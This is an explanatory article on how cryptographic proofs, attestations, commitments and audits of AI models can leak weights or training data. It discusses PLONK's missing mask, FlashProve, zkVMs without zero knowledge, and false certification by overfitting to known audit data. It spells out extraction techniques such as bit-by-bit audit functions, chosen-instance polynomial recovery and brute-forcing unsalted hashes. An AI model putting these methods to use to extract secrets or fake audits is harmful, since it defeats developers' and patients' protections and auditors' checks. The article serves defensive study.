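# How proofs, attestations and audits of AI models can leak what they protect

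## What counts as a verification artifact, and how can one leak?

A verification artifact is anything someone produces to convince others of a claim about an AI model, such as a cryptographic proof, a certificate, a statement signed by a chip, a record of the training run or an auditor's report. Developers produce them when they have to show that a model is safe, fair or lawfully trained but do not want to hand over the model itself. The prover, usually the developer, makes the claim. The verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator, a customer or a rival, checks it. An artifact leaks when somebody can learn something the prover wanted to keep secret, either from the artifact or from the process of making it.

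A bank supervisor may want to know whether a lender's mortgage model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. The supervisor could find out by obtaining the model and the applicants' records and running the model on them. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this as current practice in US bank supervision. Banks send reports to examiners and outside validators, and fairly often send the model and validation data too, so each new recipient is another possible source of a leak. The paper's prototype runs a small credit model on real US mortgage applications from 2022 and produces cryptographic proofs of the difference in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants. The examiner can check these proofs without receiving the model or the records.

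The case now fits European law better than American law. Uddin and colleagues start from SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) had already replaced by the time they published. Also, a gap in approval rates measures unequal effects, and since 21 July 2026 the federal credit rule has no longer treated a neutral-looking practice with unequal effects as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the consumer-law publication NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

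The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026. The lender's ordinary financial supervisor will normally enforce them. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the supervisor can have full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have failed or been exhausted. The confidentiality rule, *Article 78* in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need.

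A lender also cannot withhold an explanation just by claiming it is a trade secret. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator had turned away because of an automated credit score. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that considers the explanation it owes a customer a trade secret must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

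So a European supervisor can often inspect a model directly. Verification artifacts are still useful, because each hand-over creates another copy to protect and most people with a reason to check a model are not supervisors. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give the example of a rightsholder who suspects that a developer trained on her work. She has no power to inspect anything, and she and the developer may never find a third party they both trust to do it.

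### What there is to keep secret

The mortgage model of Uddin and colleagues is a logistic regression, a formula small enough to show all the parts of a model. It multiplies each of four facts about an application (income, loan amount, debt relative to income, loan relative to the value of the property) by a number, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The multipliers are weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, meaning which inputs go in, how many layers of arithmetic follow and how the layers connect. The sum for one applicant is an activation, an intermediate number that the model computes while processing a single input. The training data are the past applications from which the lender learned the weights. A large language model has the same four parts, but with billions of weights instead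 of a handful.

Developers guard weights most closely, because whoever has the weights and the architecture has the model. A lender treats them as a trade secret because a competitor could copy the scoring and an applicant could work out which answers to adjust. The most capable models could also be misused. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting about verifying AI development, notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release in early 2026 because it could help attackers find flaws in software. Withholding such a model from release would not stop someone who stole the weights from running it on their own machines. The report therefore gives both national security and commerce as reasons for secrecy.

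Architecture is usually less sensitive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues let it become public in their audit protocol, though they list this as a limitation. More people have a stake in training data. The developer may regard the collection as a trade secret, while the customers, patients or writers whose records are in it have privacy or property rights that the developer cannot waive. Activations get less attention, but each depends on both the input and the weights, so disclosing one can expose information about the user's input and the developer's weights.

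### The main kinds of artifact

A cryptographic proof is data that a verifier can check by calculation and that a prover could not feasibly have produced if the claim were false. Most proofs about models aim to be zero-knowledge, meaning roughly that they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. *FairZK* (2025), for instance, describes a system that proves a bound on a model's unfairness without revealing its weights, and reports doing so for a network with 47 million weights.

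A property certificate is a guarantee about how a model behaves, such as a bound on how differently it can treat similar people. The certificate alone does not prove that the developer computed it honestly. *FairProof* (2024) therefore pairs a fairness certificate with a proof that it was computed correctly.

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip identifying the software running on it. The chip typically signs a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. In the design from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signature covers a hash of the model's weights, so a verifier can tell which model ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) puts the hash of the model, the test code and data, and the test result under one signature.

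Training records include the data used to train a model, the order in which it was used, the random numbers, and sometimes copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier who has the data, the random seed and the final weights can replay the whole run, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note, but sharing all of these leaves nothing secret. Logs of a model in use have the same problem, since a full log of one answer contains the activations.

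Audit reports are the oldest kind of verification artifact. People with access to a model examine it and write down what they found. For example, the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the US lender Upstart and published four reports. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the last report found no evidence that the model's variables were close stand-ins for protected characteristics such as race, but did find approval disparities for Black applicants. It also described a disagreement with Upstart over an alternative model Relman Colfax had proposed.

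### Commitments

Many of these artifacts depend on a commitment, a short value that fixes some hidden data so that its owner cannot change it later. It is usually compared to a sealed envelope. The lender seals its model's weights in the envelope and leaves it with the supervisor, and anything the lender later proves about its model must be about those weights. Without this step, the lender could pass the examination with a fair model and then use an unfair one.

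Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write the operation as com = Commit(*m*; ρ), where *m* is the data, ρ is a fresh random value and com is the commitment that the prover hands over. A commitment is binding if the prover cannot feasibly cheat by opening the same com to two different sets of data. It is hiding if com reveals nothing about *m*, so the prover's secrets leak if this property fails.

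A commitment can be binding without being hiding. A plain hash, without the random value ρ, is binding because nobody can practically find two files with the same hash. But if a lender publishes the hash of either "approved" or "declined", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding ρ prevents this. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require a scheme that is both binding and hiding, but then say that publishing hashes of the data and weights would be enough in practice. This is mostly harmless for the weights of a large private model, since nobody is going to guess billions of numbers, although someone who already has a copy could confirm that it is the right one. It is riskier for individual training records. An outsider who can guess a record exactly, or who owns a photograph that may have been used, could check whether its hash is on the published list, unless the developer mixes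 a secret random value into each hash.

### Three routes of leakage

Secrets can leak because the claim itself reveals something about them, because the artifact contains more information than the claim, or because the process that produces the artifact exposes them. These routes need different remedies, since closing one may leave the others open.

An informative claim reveals something no matter how well the prover protects the evidence for it. If an employer publishes the average salary of two colleagues, each can work out what the other earns. Similarly, the lender's approval gap is itself a fact about the model and its customers. Uddin and colleagues calculate that a pass or fail against a threshold discloses at most one bit, and that these bits add up over repeated examinations. However, their verifier also sees totals, and they acknowledge that zero knowledge does not limit what the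 totals reveal about the underlying data. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the user may propose any audit function, and the developer publishes its output with a proof. The protocol guarantees that the user learns nothing except that output, but a function that returned the weights would satisfy this guarantee. Somebody therefore has to decide which functions are safe to run, since the cryptography does not determine this.

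A verification artifact can leak by revealing more than the claim it is meant to prove. A customer who shows a barman an identity card to prove that she is over eighteen also reveals her name, her exact date of birth and perhaps her address. Some efficient proofs of what a model computed similarly reveal extra information. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the full trace of a computation and then opens a few randomly chosen entries. This takes far less computation than a full cryptographic proof, but the opened entries are pieces of the model's internal state. Each proof in *Sable* (2026), a proof system for large language models, also opens part of the trace and of the committed weights. According to its documentation, a client who collected enough proofs could recover every weight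 by linear algebra. The designers intend the present version for models whose weights anyone can download, where this reveals nothing new. A closed model would need the hiding layer that they plan to add.

Producing a verification artifact can leak information even if the finished artifact doesn't. The leak happens through side channels, meaning information that escapes through how a computation runs, such as its duration, memory use or power draw. For example, if a check takes longer on some inputs than on others, someone who times it can learn about the inputs even if the result is only "yes" or "no". Power draw can also serve as evidence. The AViD workshop discussed sensors that would record it to show what kind of work a data centre is doing. The difficulty is making the readings detailed enough to classify the work but too coarse to reveal its secrets.

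An audit can also leak data through the people who conduct it. In March 2021 the New York State Department of Financial Services (2021) published its report on complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. Banking Dive reported that the department had analysed underwriting data on roughly 400,000 New Yorkers to reach its conclusions. Because the investigators had these records, the data's safety depended on how the department handled them, whatever the published report disclosed.

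A zero-knowledge proof addresses the second of these problems, information in the artifact beyond the claim itself. The parties still have to choose the claim, and the proof doesn't protect information that leaks from the machine or office where the prover generates it.

### False certificates, and the auditor's own secrets

Leakage means that a true claim reveals too much. The opposite failure is false certification, where a claim passes the check although the model lacks the property people take it to have. Luck and colleagues show that this can happen even when the cryptography is intact. A dishonest developer who knows the audit data in advance constructs special training data and trains on it in the ordinary way. The resulting model scores over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. The proof is valid because the model does reach 99% on the data named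 in the statement, but it has little value. Of the nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly open to this kind of attack. False certification has its own literature and remedies, and is a separate subject from disclosure.

The two overlap in the audit data. As a remedy, Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of both the model and its training set, so the developer must commit to the model before seeing the test. Once the developer has learned much of a test set, the auditor cannot safely use it again. The auditor therefore also has secrets to protect, including unpublished test questions. The AViD report mentions that evaluations in security work may contain classified material. In *Attestable Audits*, the developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and data, both encrypted, to a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated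 area whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read.

Even when the auditor keeps the test questions hidden, the results can leak information about them. A developer who can submit successive versions of a model and see the exact score each time gradually learns what scores well on the hidden questions.

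## What does a zero-knowledge proof about a model hide, and what does it show?

Every zero-knowledge proof has a public statement and a secret, called the witness, that makes the statement true. In the mortgage example, the statement could be that the model inside a particular commitment gave a particular applicant a score of 0.71. The witness would be the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computed to get from the application to the score.

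A proof system is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. It is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Soundness protects the verifier, zero knowledge protects the prover, and a system can have either property without the other.

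Proofs about models usually need a stronger kind of soundness, called knowledge soundness, which means that the prover must possess the witness. A hash is far shorter than the weights of a large model, so many other files have the same hash, even though nobody can find one. Proving only that matching weights exist would therefore establish little, so the lender has to prove that it holds them.

### The simulator test

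"Learns nothing" has an exact definition, which a game with two balls illustrates. Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince her colour-blind friend Ben that the colours differ, without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows Anna the balls and asks whether he swapped them. Anna can tell from the colours. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

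Ben now has a record of twenty coin tosses and twenty correct answers. He could make a similar record alone by tossing a coin twenty times and writing the matching answer beside each result, as if Anna had given it. Nobody could tell the two records apart, because both consist of random tosses followed by correct answers. Anything Ben could work out from the real record he could also work out from the fake one, which he can make without knowing the colours. So the real record cannot help him find the red ball.

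A simulator is a procedure that produces such records without access to the secret. A proof system is zero-knowledge if a simulator exists for every way a verifier might behave, including breaking the rules to try to learn more.

Anna convinced Ben by answering without seeing the coin. Because Ben could have forged the written record, it would convince nobody else, which is a problem for a developer who wants to publish a proof for strangers to check. Most published proofs about models therefore replace the coin tosses with the output of a hash function, applied to what the prover has already committed to, so the prover cannot pick convenient questions. In the security analysis, the simulator can choose the hash function's outputs, which no real prover can do.

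In the ball game, the real and simulated records have exactly the same probabilities. Many practical systems guarantee only that no feasible computation could tell the two apart. This guarantee depends on an assumption about what attackers can compute. If that assumption later failed, someone who had kept an old proof could try to extract the information it was meant to hide.

### Proving one answer, step by step

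Running a trained model on an input is called inference. A proof of inference shows that the committed weights *W* produce the output *y* from the input *x*. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for doing this with a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without talking to the prover. The provider publishes a hash of the weights, H(*W*). It also turns the model into a circuit, which is a list of equations that the numbers in an honest run must satisfy. From the circuit it derives a large proving key for itself and a small verification key for everyone else.

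The equations must use whole numbers, but ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. *Sable* explains that the result can change with the order of the additions or the number of requests the chip handles at once, and that one changed token (a word or piece of a word) changes every token after it. Designers therefore write an integer version of the model in which the inputs determine every rounding step.

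Rounding shows how an operation becomes an equation. Suppose the model has to divide *a* by *c* and round to the nearest whole number *b*. In the method of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the prover also supplies a remainder *r* and shows that

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, with *r* at least 0 and less than 2*c*.

For 17 divided by 5, the rounded answer is 3 and the remainder is 9, since 34 + 5 = 30 + 9. A prover who claimed the answer was 2 could balance the equation with a remainder of 19, but the check would fail because the remainder must be less than 10. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

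The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number, much as a twelve-hour clock shows 15:00 as 3:00. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. If an intermediate number could grow past the prime, a dishonest prover could replace that number with a different one that wraps to the same value. The designers have to show that every quantity in the model stays small enough to prevent this.

The provider then runs the integer model on *x*, commits to all the intermediate values, and must show that they satisfy the equations. Random tests let the verifier check this without repeating the work. For example, one can check whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B* by picking a random vector *v* and comparing *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*. This takes much less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong *C* almost always fails. Proof systems apply similar tests to committed numbers that the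 verifier never sees in full.

The prover would leak the weights if it answered these tests directly. Suppose it had to give the combination *s* = 3*w*₁ + 5*w*₂ of two secret weights. The verifier would then have one equation about them, and a second, independent combination would determine both. *Sable*'s proofs reveal combinations of this kind, and about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights, according to an estimate in *Sable*'s documentation.

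A zero-knowledge system adds a random number *r*, called a mask, to the answer *s*. The prover commits to *r* in advance and replies with *s* + *r*. If the arithmetic wraps around at 101 and *r* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, then so is *s* + *r*, whatever the weights are. A simulator without access to the weights can therefore imitate the reply by picking a number in that range at random. Each mask works only once, because anyone who received two replies with the same mask could subtract one from the other and cancel it.

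Finally, the verifier receives *x*, *y*, the commitment and the proof. It uses the verification key to check the proof, without needing the weights, and accepts or rejects it.

### What the verifier still sees

The simulator must be given the public statement before it can imitate a proof about it, so whatever the simulator is given, the proof may disclose. In the design of South and colleagues, this includes the model's input and output, the hash of its weights and, in effect, its architecture, while the weights and activations stay hidden. A mortgage applicant who forwarded such a proof to a journalist would also have to forward her income and loan amount, or the journalist could not check it. Designers can hide an item by replacing it with a commitment, as Uddin and colleagues did with the applicants' records.

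Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives an unusually full list of what a proof about a commercial chatbot may reveal. The simulator may see what the service already returns to the customer, such as the reply and token counts, along with the commitment to the model, upper limits on the model's size, the published rules for refusing requests and a public log of outages. Everything else should stay hidden, including the provider's secret instructions to the model, the model's unseen reasoning and the number format of its weights. Song also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets.

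Even a missing proof can leak information. A provider may serve the ordinary floating-point model to customers and use the integer version only for proofs. When the two produce different tokens, the provider cannot prove the reply it gave. Whether the tokens differ depends on hidden activations, so each failure reveals a little about those activations to the customer. Song argues that if this ever happens, an attacker with enough queries can distinguish the real service from a simulated one, so the service is not strictly zero-knowledge.

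The provider could avoid such failures by serving the integer model itself, though this would reduce quality somewhat. *Sable*'s integer version of one 32-billion-parameter model gives the same most likely next token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Song's system instead proves randomly chosen pieces of the real floating-point computation, allowing for rounding. This guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song also leaves open how to construct a simulator for the fastest version of the system.

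### Hiding the architecture

Most systems make the model's architecture public because the verifier needs to know which equations to check. The equations follow the architecture, so they reveal how many layers the model has, how large its matrices are and how they connect. Even if the provider withheld the equations, the length of the proof or the time taken to make it could indicate the model's size.

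One remedy is for the provider to add dummy layers until the circuit reaches a standard size, so that the verifier learns only an upper limit on the model's size. South and colleagues mention that this could disguise the number of layers, but the proof would grow. Song's published size limits work on the same principle. They still reveal the rough dimensions of ordinary models, and Song leaves the harder task of making models with different architectures indistinguishable for later work.

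Work on matrix computations presented at the ASIACRYPT 2025 cryptography conference instead treats a neural network as a graph of basic matrix operations and puts the claim about each operation into a common format. The prover starts with a claim about the model's output and reduces it, one operation at a time, to claims about the input and the committed weights. The record of these reductions would expose the graph, so the prover keeps it secret and produces a second proof, which shows that it has a record that would pass every check. The verifier sees only this second proof and can check it without knowing the graph.

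Hiding a model's architecture matters more to a company whose model design is part of its competitive advantage than to a bank with a four-variable formula. It can also make a proof less informative, because a verifier who cannot see the architecture can rely only on the properties named in the statement being proved. The verifier would not notice, for example, that a supposedly large model has only a few layers.

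### Benchmark scores and training runs

A proof of one answer shows little about how good a model is. South and colleagues extended the idea to benchmark scores in 2024. The provider runs the model on every question in a test set and proves each answer. Every proof contains the same H(*W*), so the verifier knows that one model produced all the answers. A customer who later doubts that the provider is still using that model can demand a proof for her own query and compare the hashes.

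Their demonstrations used small models, including a digit classifier, a face generator and a language model with roughly GPT-2's design. Generating proofs was slow, so they suggested giving the customer an answer immediately and the proof later. For the digit classifier, all the test proofs together took up less than 100 megabytes.

What the proofs disclose depends on how the provider packages them. The simplest method is to publish them all, so that anyone can calculate the score. This also reveals every answer the model gave, and South and colleagues point out that a rival could use these answers to train a copy. Alternatively, the provider can publish only the score, with a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. This protects the model better, but outsiders can no longer use the full answers to discover, for example, that a face recognition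 system with good overall accuracy does much worse on some groups of people.

ZkAudit, a protocol by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer commits to each training record and uses a public source of random numbers to set the order of the records in training. It then proves, batch by batch, that it computed the weight updates correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights. Anyone who checks the proofs knows that the committed model came from the committed data, but not whether the data were suitable. The protocol also does not protect against tampering with the records beforehand.

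The ZkAudit experiments covered image classifiers and simple recommender systems, all tiny by current standards. The full cost was as low as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a recommender. Proving a training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision tested and 328 seconds with three more binary digits, although checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second in both cases. ZkAudit's lasting contribution is probably its second stage, in which the developer runs an audit function the user chooses.

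### What a chosen audit function could extract

ZkAudit does not limit what the audit function *F* may return, so an auditor who can choose *F* freely can extract secrets through valid proofs.

The mortgage model has four multipliers. If the lender stores each as a 32-bit number, they contain 128 bits. An auditor could learn all four through 128 yes-or-no audits by asking whether each bit is 1. No single answer would look alarming. Large models contain far too many bits to extract one at a time, but an audit function can return more than one bit per audit. An accuracy figure with fifteen decimal places can hold about fifty bits, and whoever writes the function could encode pieces of the weights in the last digits.

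Training data are easier to extract, because an attacker may want only one bit about one person. A rightsholder may legitimately ask whether her photograph is in the training set, but the same query on a hospital's data reveals whether a named patient was treated there. Banning questions about individuals would not prevent such leaks. An auditor could ask how many records contain a certain diagnosis, then ask for the count excluding people born on a particular date in a particular village. If only one person fits that description, the difference between the two counts reveals whether she has the diagnosis.

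An audit function can also run the model on inputs the auditor chooses and return the outputs, which could be used to copy the model.

The developer has some protection because it is the one that executes *F* and can read it first. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues introduce audits as tests of properties that the provider and the user have agreed on. The developer must be able to refuse some functions to protect itself from a hostile auditor, but if it can refuse any function, it can refuse the ones with embarrassing answers. The parties therefore need to agree on which functions are acceptable before anyone knows the results. They also need to take earlier questions into account, because a question that is harmless alone may reveal protected information when its answer is combined with earlier ones.

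### FlashProve

FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source software in November 2026, is the largest demonstration so far of a proof that hides a language model's weights. Anthropic had earlier publicly promised to develop such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) attributes the work to the fact that a customer cannot tell whether a reply came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted, or whether an attacker altered the text. For an outside evaluator, the model that passed its tests may not be the one the public is using.

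Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The provider first spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the other figures. One H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length, is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads and about 21 seconds on a single thread. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

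These figures are a large advance. The only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). However, the speed depends on handling many requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 111 tokens a second for batches of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request. At 72 times the normal cost, a provider could more easily prove a sample of replies, or those that a customer challenges, than all of them.

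The hiding also has a limit. *Sable* reports that one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests a batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly 16 million. This is more than enough for an experiment, but a popular service that proved every reply would reach the limit quickly and have to make new commitments regularly. *Sable*'s own commitment can serve any number of proofs, but it does not hide the weights.

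A FlashProve proof does not fully establish that a model wrote a given reply. According to *Sable*, a proof by default checks only whether a single token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither setting checks the random choices that chatbots normally make among likely words, and a reply that someone cut short still passes. The proof also applies to an integer version of Maverick, whose top choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. *Sable* covers whole replies, including the random choices, but without zero knowledge. A valid proof also does not show how much computation the provider did, since the provider could have committed to weights that make most of the arithmetic trivial.

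Maverick is a mixture of experts, which creates an extra secrecy problem. Its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small calculation decides which of them process each token. Only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. The choice of experts depends on the text and the weights, so a proof that disclosed it would reveal something about the weights. Song lists this choice among the things a proof should protect. Anthropic states that the proof reveals nothing about the weights, and if that is right, the proof must hide the choice too. But FlashProve saves work by processing only the active parameters, so its running time or memory use could in principle vary with the choice of experts, even if the finished proof does not.

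Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wanted machine-checked proofs partly because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof.

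The Lean proofs apply to the protocol as the team wrote it in Lean. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, and that a person still has to check that the Lean statements mean what they should. No part of the prover has been formally verified. This gap matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A correct verifier will reject false claims whatever software the prover runs, but secrecy depends on random masks that the prover's software adds. If a bug made that software use the same mask twice, the proofs would still pass every check but would leak information about the weights. In the test on Maverick, no harm would have revealed such a leak, because Meta had already published the weights.

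## How have zero-knowledge proofs and commitments leaked?

PLONK, one of the most widely used proof systems, was published in 2019 without a mask it needed to be zero-knowledge, and the flaw wasn't fixed until June 2022. Several real systems use PLONK or build on it, including the anonymous currency Zcash. Its designers had argued only informally that it was zero-knowledge. Sefranek found the flaw while trying to write a formal proof, as he describes in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* (2024).

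### The missing mask in PLONK

PLONK's prover stores its secret numbers as the values of a polynomial at agreed points. The verifier learns the polynomial's value at a few other points, which is enough to test all the equations at once. Without protection, these values could reveal the secrets. For example, if two secret weights are the heights of a straight line at *X* = 1 and *X* = 2, anyone who learns the line's heights at *X* = 5 and *X* = 6 can draw it and read off both weights.

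Blinding prevents this by adding a random term that equals zero at the agreed points. For a single secret *w* stored at *X* = 1, the prover picks random numbers ρ₁ and ρ₂ and uses

*A*(*X*) = *w* + (ρ₁*X* + ρ₂)(*X* − 1).

At *X* = 1 the last bracket is zero, so *A*(1) is still *w*. At every other point the value is random. Two random numbers hide *w* from someone who sees two values, but hiding it from someone who sees three would require a third random number.

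PLONK blinded these polynomials correctly and went wrong in a later step. To show that all the equations hold, the prover divides one large polynomial by another and commits to the quotient, *T*. The quotient is about three times as long as the other polynomials, so the prover cuts it into three parts to avoid needing larger public parameters:

*T*(*X*) = *T*₁(*X*) + *X*ⁿ⁺² *T*₂(*X*) + *X*²ⁿ⁺⁴ *T*₃(*X*),

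where *n* is the number of steps in the computation. Under the original specification, the prover committed to the three parts as they were, without adding any fresh randomness.

Sefranek noticed the problem because he could not build a simulator, a procedure that must imitate a proof without knowing the secret. His attempt could compute the correct value of *T*, but not the values of its three parts. A vast number of combinations gave the right total, and the real prover's secret and masks determined which one appeared in the proof, so the separate parts contained information that the total did not.

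Sefranek and PLONK's designers repaired the specification in the version of 29 June 2022. The prover now picks two more random numbers, *r* and *s*. It adds *rX*ⁿ⁺² to *T*₁ and subtracts *r* from *T*₂, then adds *sX*ⁿ⁺² to *T*₂ and subtracts *s* from *T*₃. These changes cancel when the verifier combines the parts, so *T* stays the same, but each part on its own now looks random.

Developers then had to change their provers. According to *HVZK Fix in Plonk Prover* (2022), a note on the repair for the payment service Aztec Connect, the verification algorithm stayed the same. Verification therefore did not reveal that the old proofs lacked a mask, since they passed the same checks as the new ones.

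### How much the old proofs revealed

Sefranek also proved that the old version failed witness indistinguishability, a weaker test than zero knowledge. The attacker chooses a statement and two secrets that both make it true. The prover makes a proof with one of the secrets, and the attacker tries to tell which. The statement might be "I know two numbers and their product", with 2, 3 and 6 as one secret and 4, 5 and 20 as the other.

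For this statement, the second part of the quotient is ρ₁ρ₃, where ρ₁ is one of the random numbers hiding the first factor and ρ₃ is one of those hiding the second. The attacker first assumes that the prover used 2, 3 and 6. On that assumption, other values in the proof give him enough equations to calculate ρ₁ and ρ₃. He multiplies them and compares their product with the leaked one. If they match, the prover almost certainly used 2, 3 and 6. Otherwise, it used 4, 5 and 20. Sefranek explains how to extend the method to larger computations.

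This attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof contains the values he needs only in the form *g*ˣ, and recovering *x* means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody can do at the sizes that PLONK uses. The attacker also chose both candidate witnesses himself and only had to tell them apart, so the attack did not recover an unknown witness. Sefranek leaves open whether an attacker with realistic computing power could learn anything from an old proof.

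The flaw matters most for information that must stay secret for a long time, because a large enough quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms, which would make the attack on old proofs feasible. Proofs from the repaired version should withstand such a computer, because Sefranek proved that even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns essentially nothing from them.

### Proofs without zero knowledge

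PLONK's designers left out a mask by mistake, but other developers leave masks out on purpose because many of their users only want short proofs that are quick to check. This is common in zkVMs, tools that prove an ordinary program ran correctly without developers having to write the equations themselves. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* reports that most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the user wraps their proofs in a second proof. People in the field often use "zk" to mean only that a proof is short.

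Nicolas Mohnblatt's *Chosen-Instance Attack* (Bain Capital Crypto, 2024) explains how short proofs can together leak a secret. Many systems reveal, in each proof, at least one value of the polynomial that contains the secret. If the mortgage model's four weights lie on a cubic curve, four such values determine the curve and therefore the weights. Recovering a polynomial that holds a million weights would take about a million proofs at one value each, but systems based on hash functions usually reveal 20 to 50 values per proof, so about 20,000 to 50,000 proofs would be enough.

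The attacker needs proofs of different statements that share the same secret, since asking for the same proof again would reveal the same values. Mohnblatt points out that ordinary applications often produce such proofs. For example, to stop people from reusing old proofs, a service may require a new public serial number in each one, which changes the statement but not the secret. A model's weights also stay the same from one customer's question to the next, while the activations change, so the attack is simplest if the system keeps the weights in a separate polynomial.

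At least two current zkVMs leave zero knowledge off by default. One is Jolt, from a16z crypto, which added zero knowledge as an option in 2026. Jolt's prover used to send some intermediate values to the verifier in the clear. With the option on, it instead sends hiding commitments to those values and a second proof that they would have passed the verifier's checks. This adds only about 3 kilobytes to the proof and almost no time.

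However, a developer has to turn on Jolt's zero-knowledge protection. Without it, a verifier may be able to extract the prover's inputs from a proof, according to *Jolt Alpha*, a16z crypto's documentation for the tool. If the developer marks an input as private, Jolt will not compile the program until she turns zero knowledge on. But she can also mark the input as "untrusted advice", which withholds it from the verifier but does not trigger this check. Jolt's alternative backend, Akita, does not support zero knowledge. The program is always public, so a developer who wrote a model's weights into the code, instead of supplying them as a private input, would disclose them.

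The other is SP1, made by Succinct. By default, it outputs a list of STARKs, a type of proof, according to *zkVM exploration*, a post on the Anoma forum. Succinct's *Security Model* says that these are not currently zero-knowledge. Users who need secrecy have to choose one of the two formats that wrap the STARKs in a zero-knowledge proof.

The same gap exists in folding, a technique that merges many claims into one so the prover can handle very long computations. *LatticeBlindFold* (Dall'Ava, 2026) states that essentially every folding scheme beyond the early scheme Nova leaks information about the secrets it merges. A developer who wants to hide a model therefore has to check that the tool is zero-knowledge in the exact configuration she plans to use.

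### Commitments that anyone can test

A commitment can leak without any proof attached to it. Suppose a hospital trains a model and publishes a plain hash of each training record, so that it cannot later swap records. Each record consists of a patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. A century contains about 36,500 birth dates, and the United States has about 42,000 postcodes, so the number of possible records is

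36,500 × 2 × 42,000 ≈ 3.1 billion.

A single graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so an attacker could hash every possible record in about three seconds. Comparing the results with the published list would reveal every record on it.

Adding more information to the records may add little protection. If each record also contained one of 1,000 diagnosis codes, the full search would take about 51 minutes. But an attacker who already knew a patient's birth date, sex and postcode would need to try only 1,000 hashes to find her diagnosis.

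The hospital can prevent this by adding a salt, the secret random value used in hiding commitments. The attacker would then have to guess the salt as well as the record, and a 256-bit salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Some anonymous payment systems already do this. *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger, 2024) gives the example of Zerocash, the design behind Zcash, which hashes each coin's value together with a 256-bit random number.

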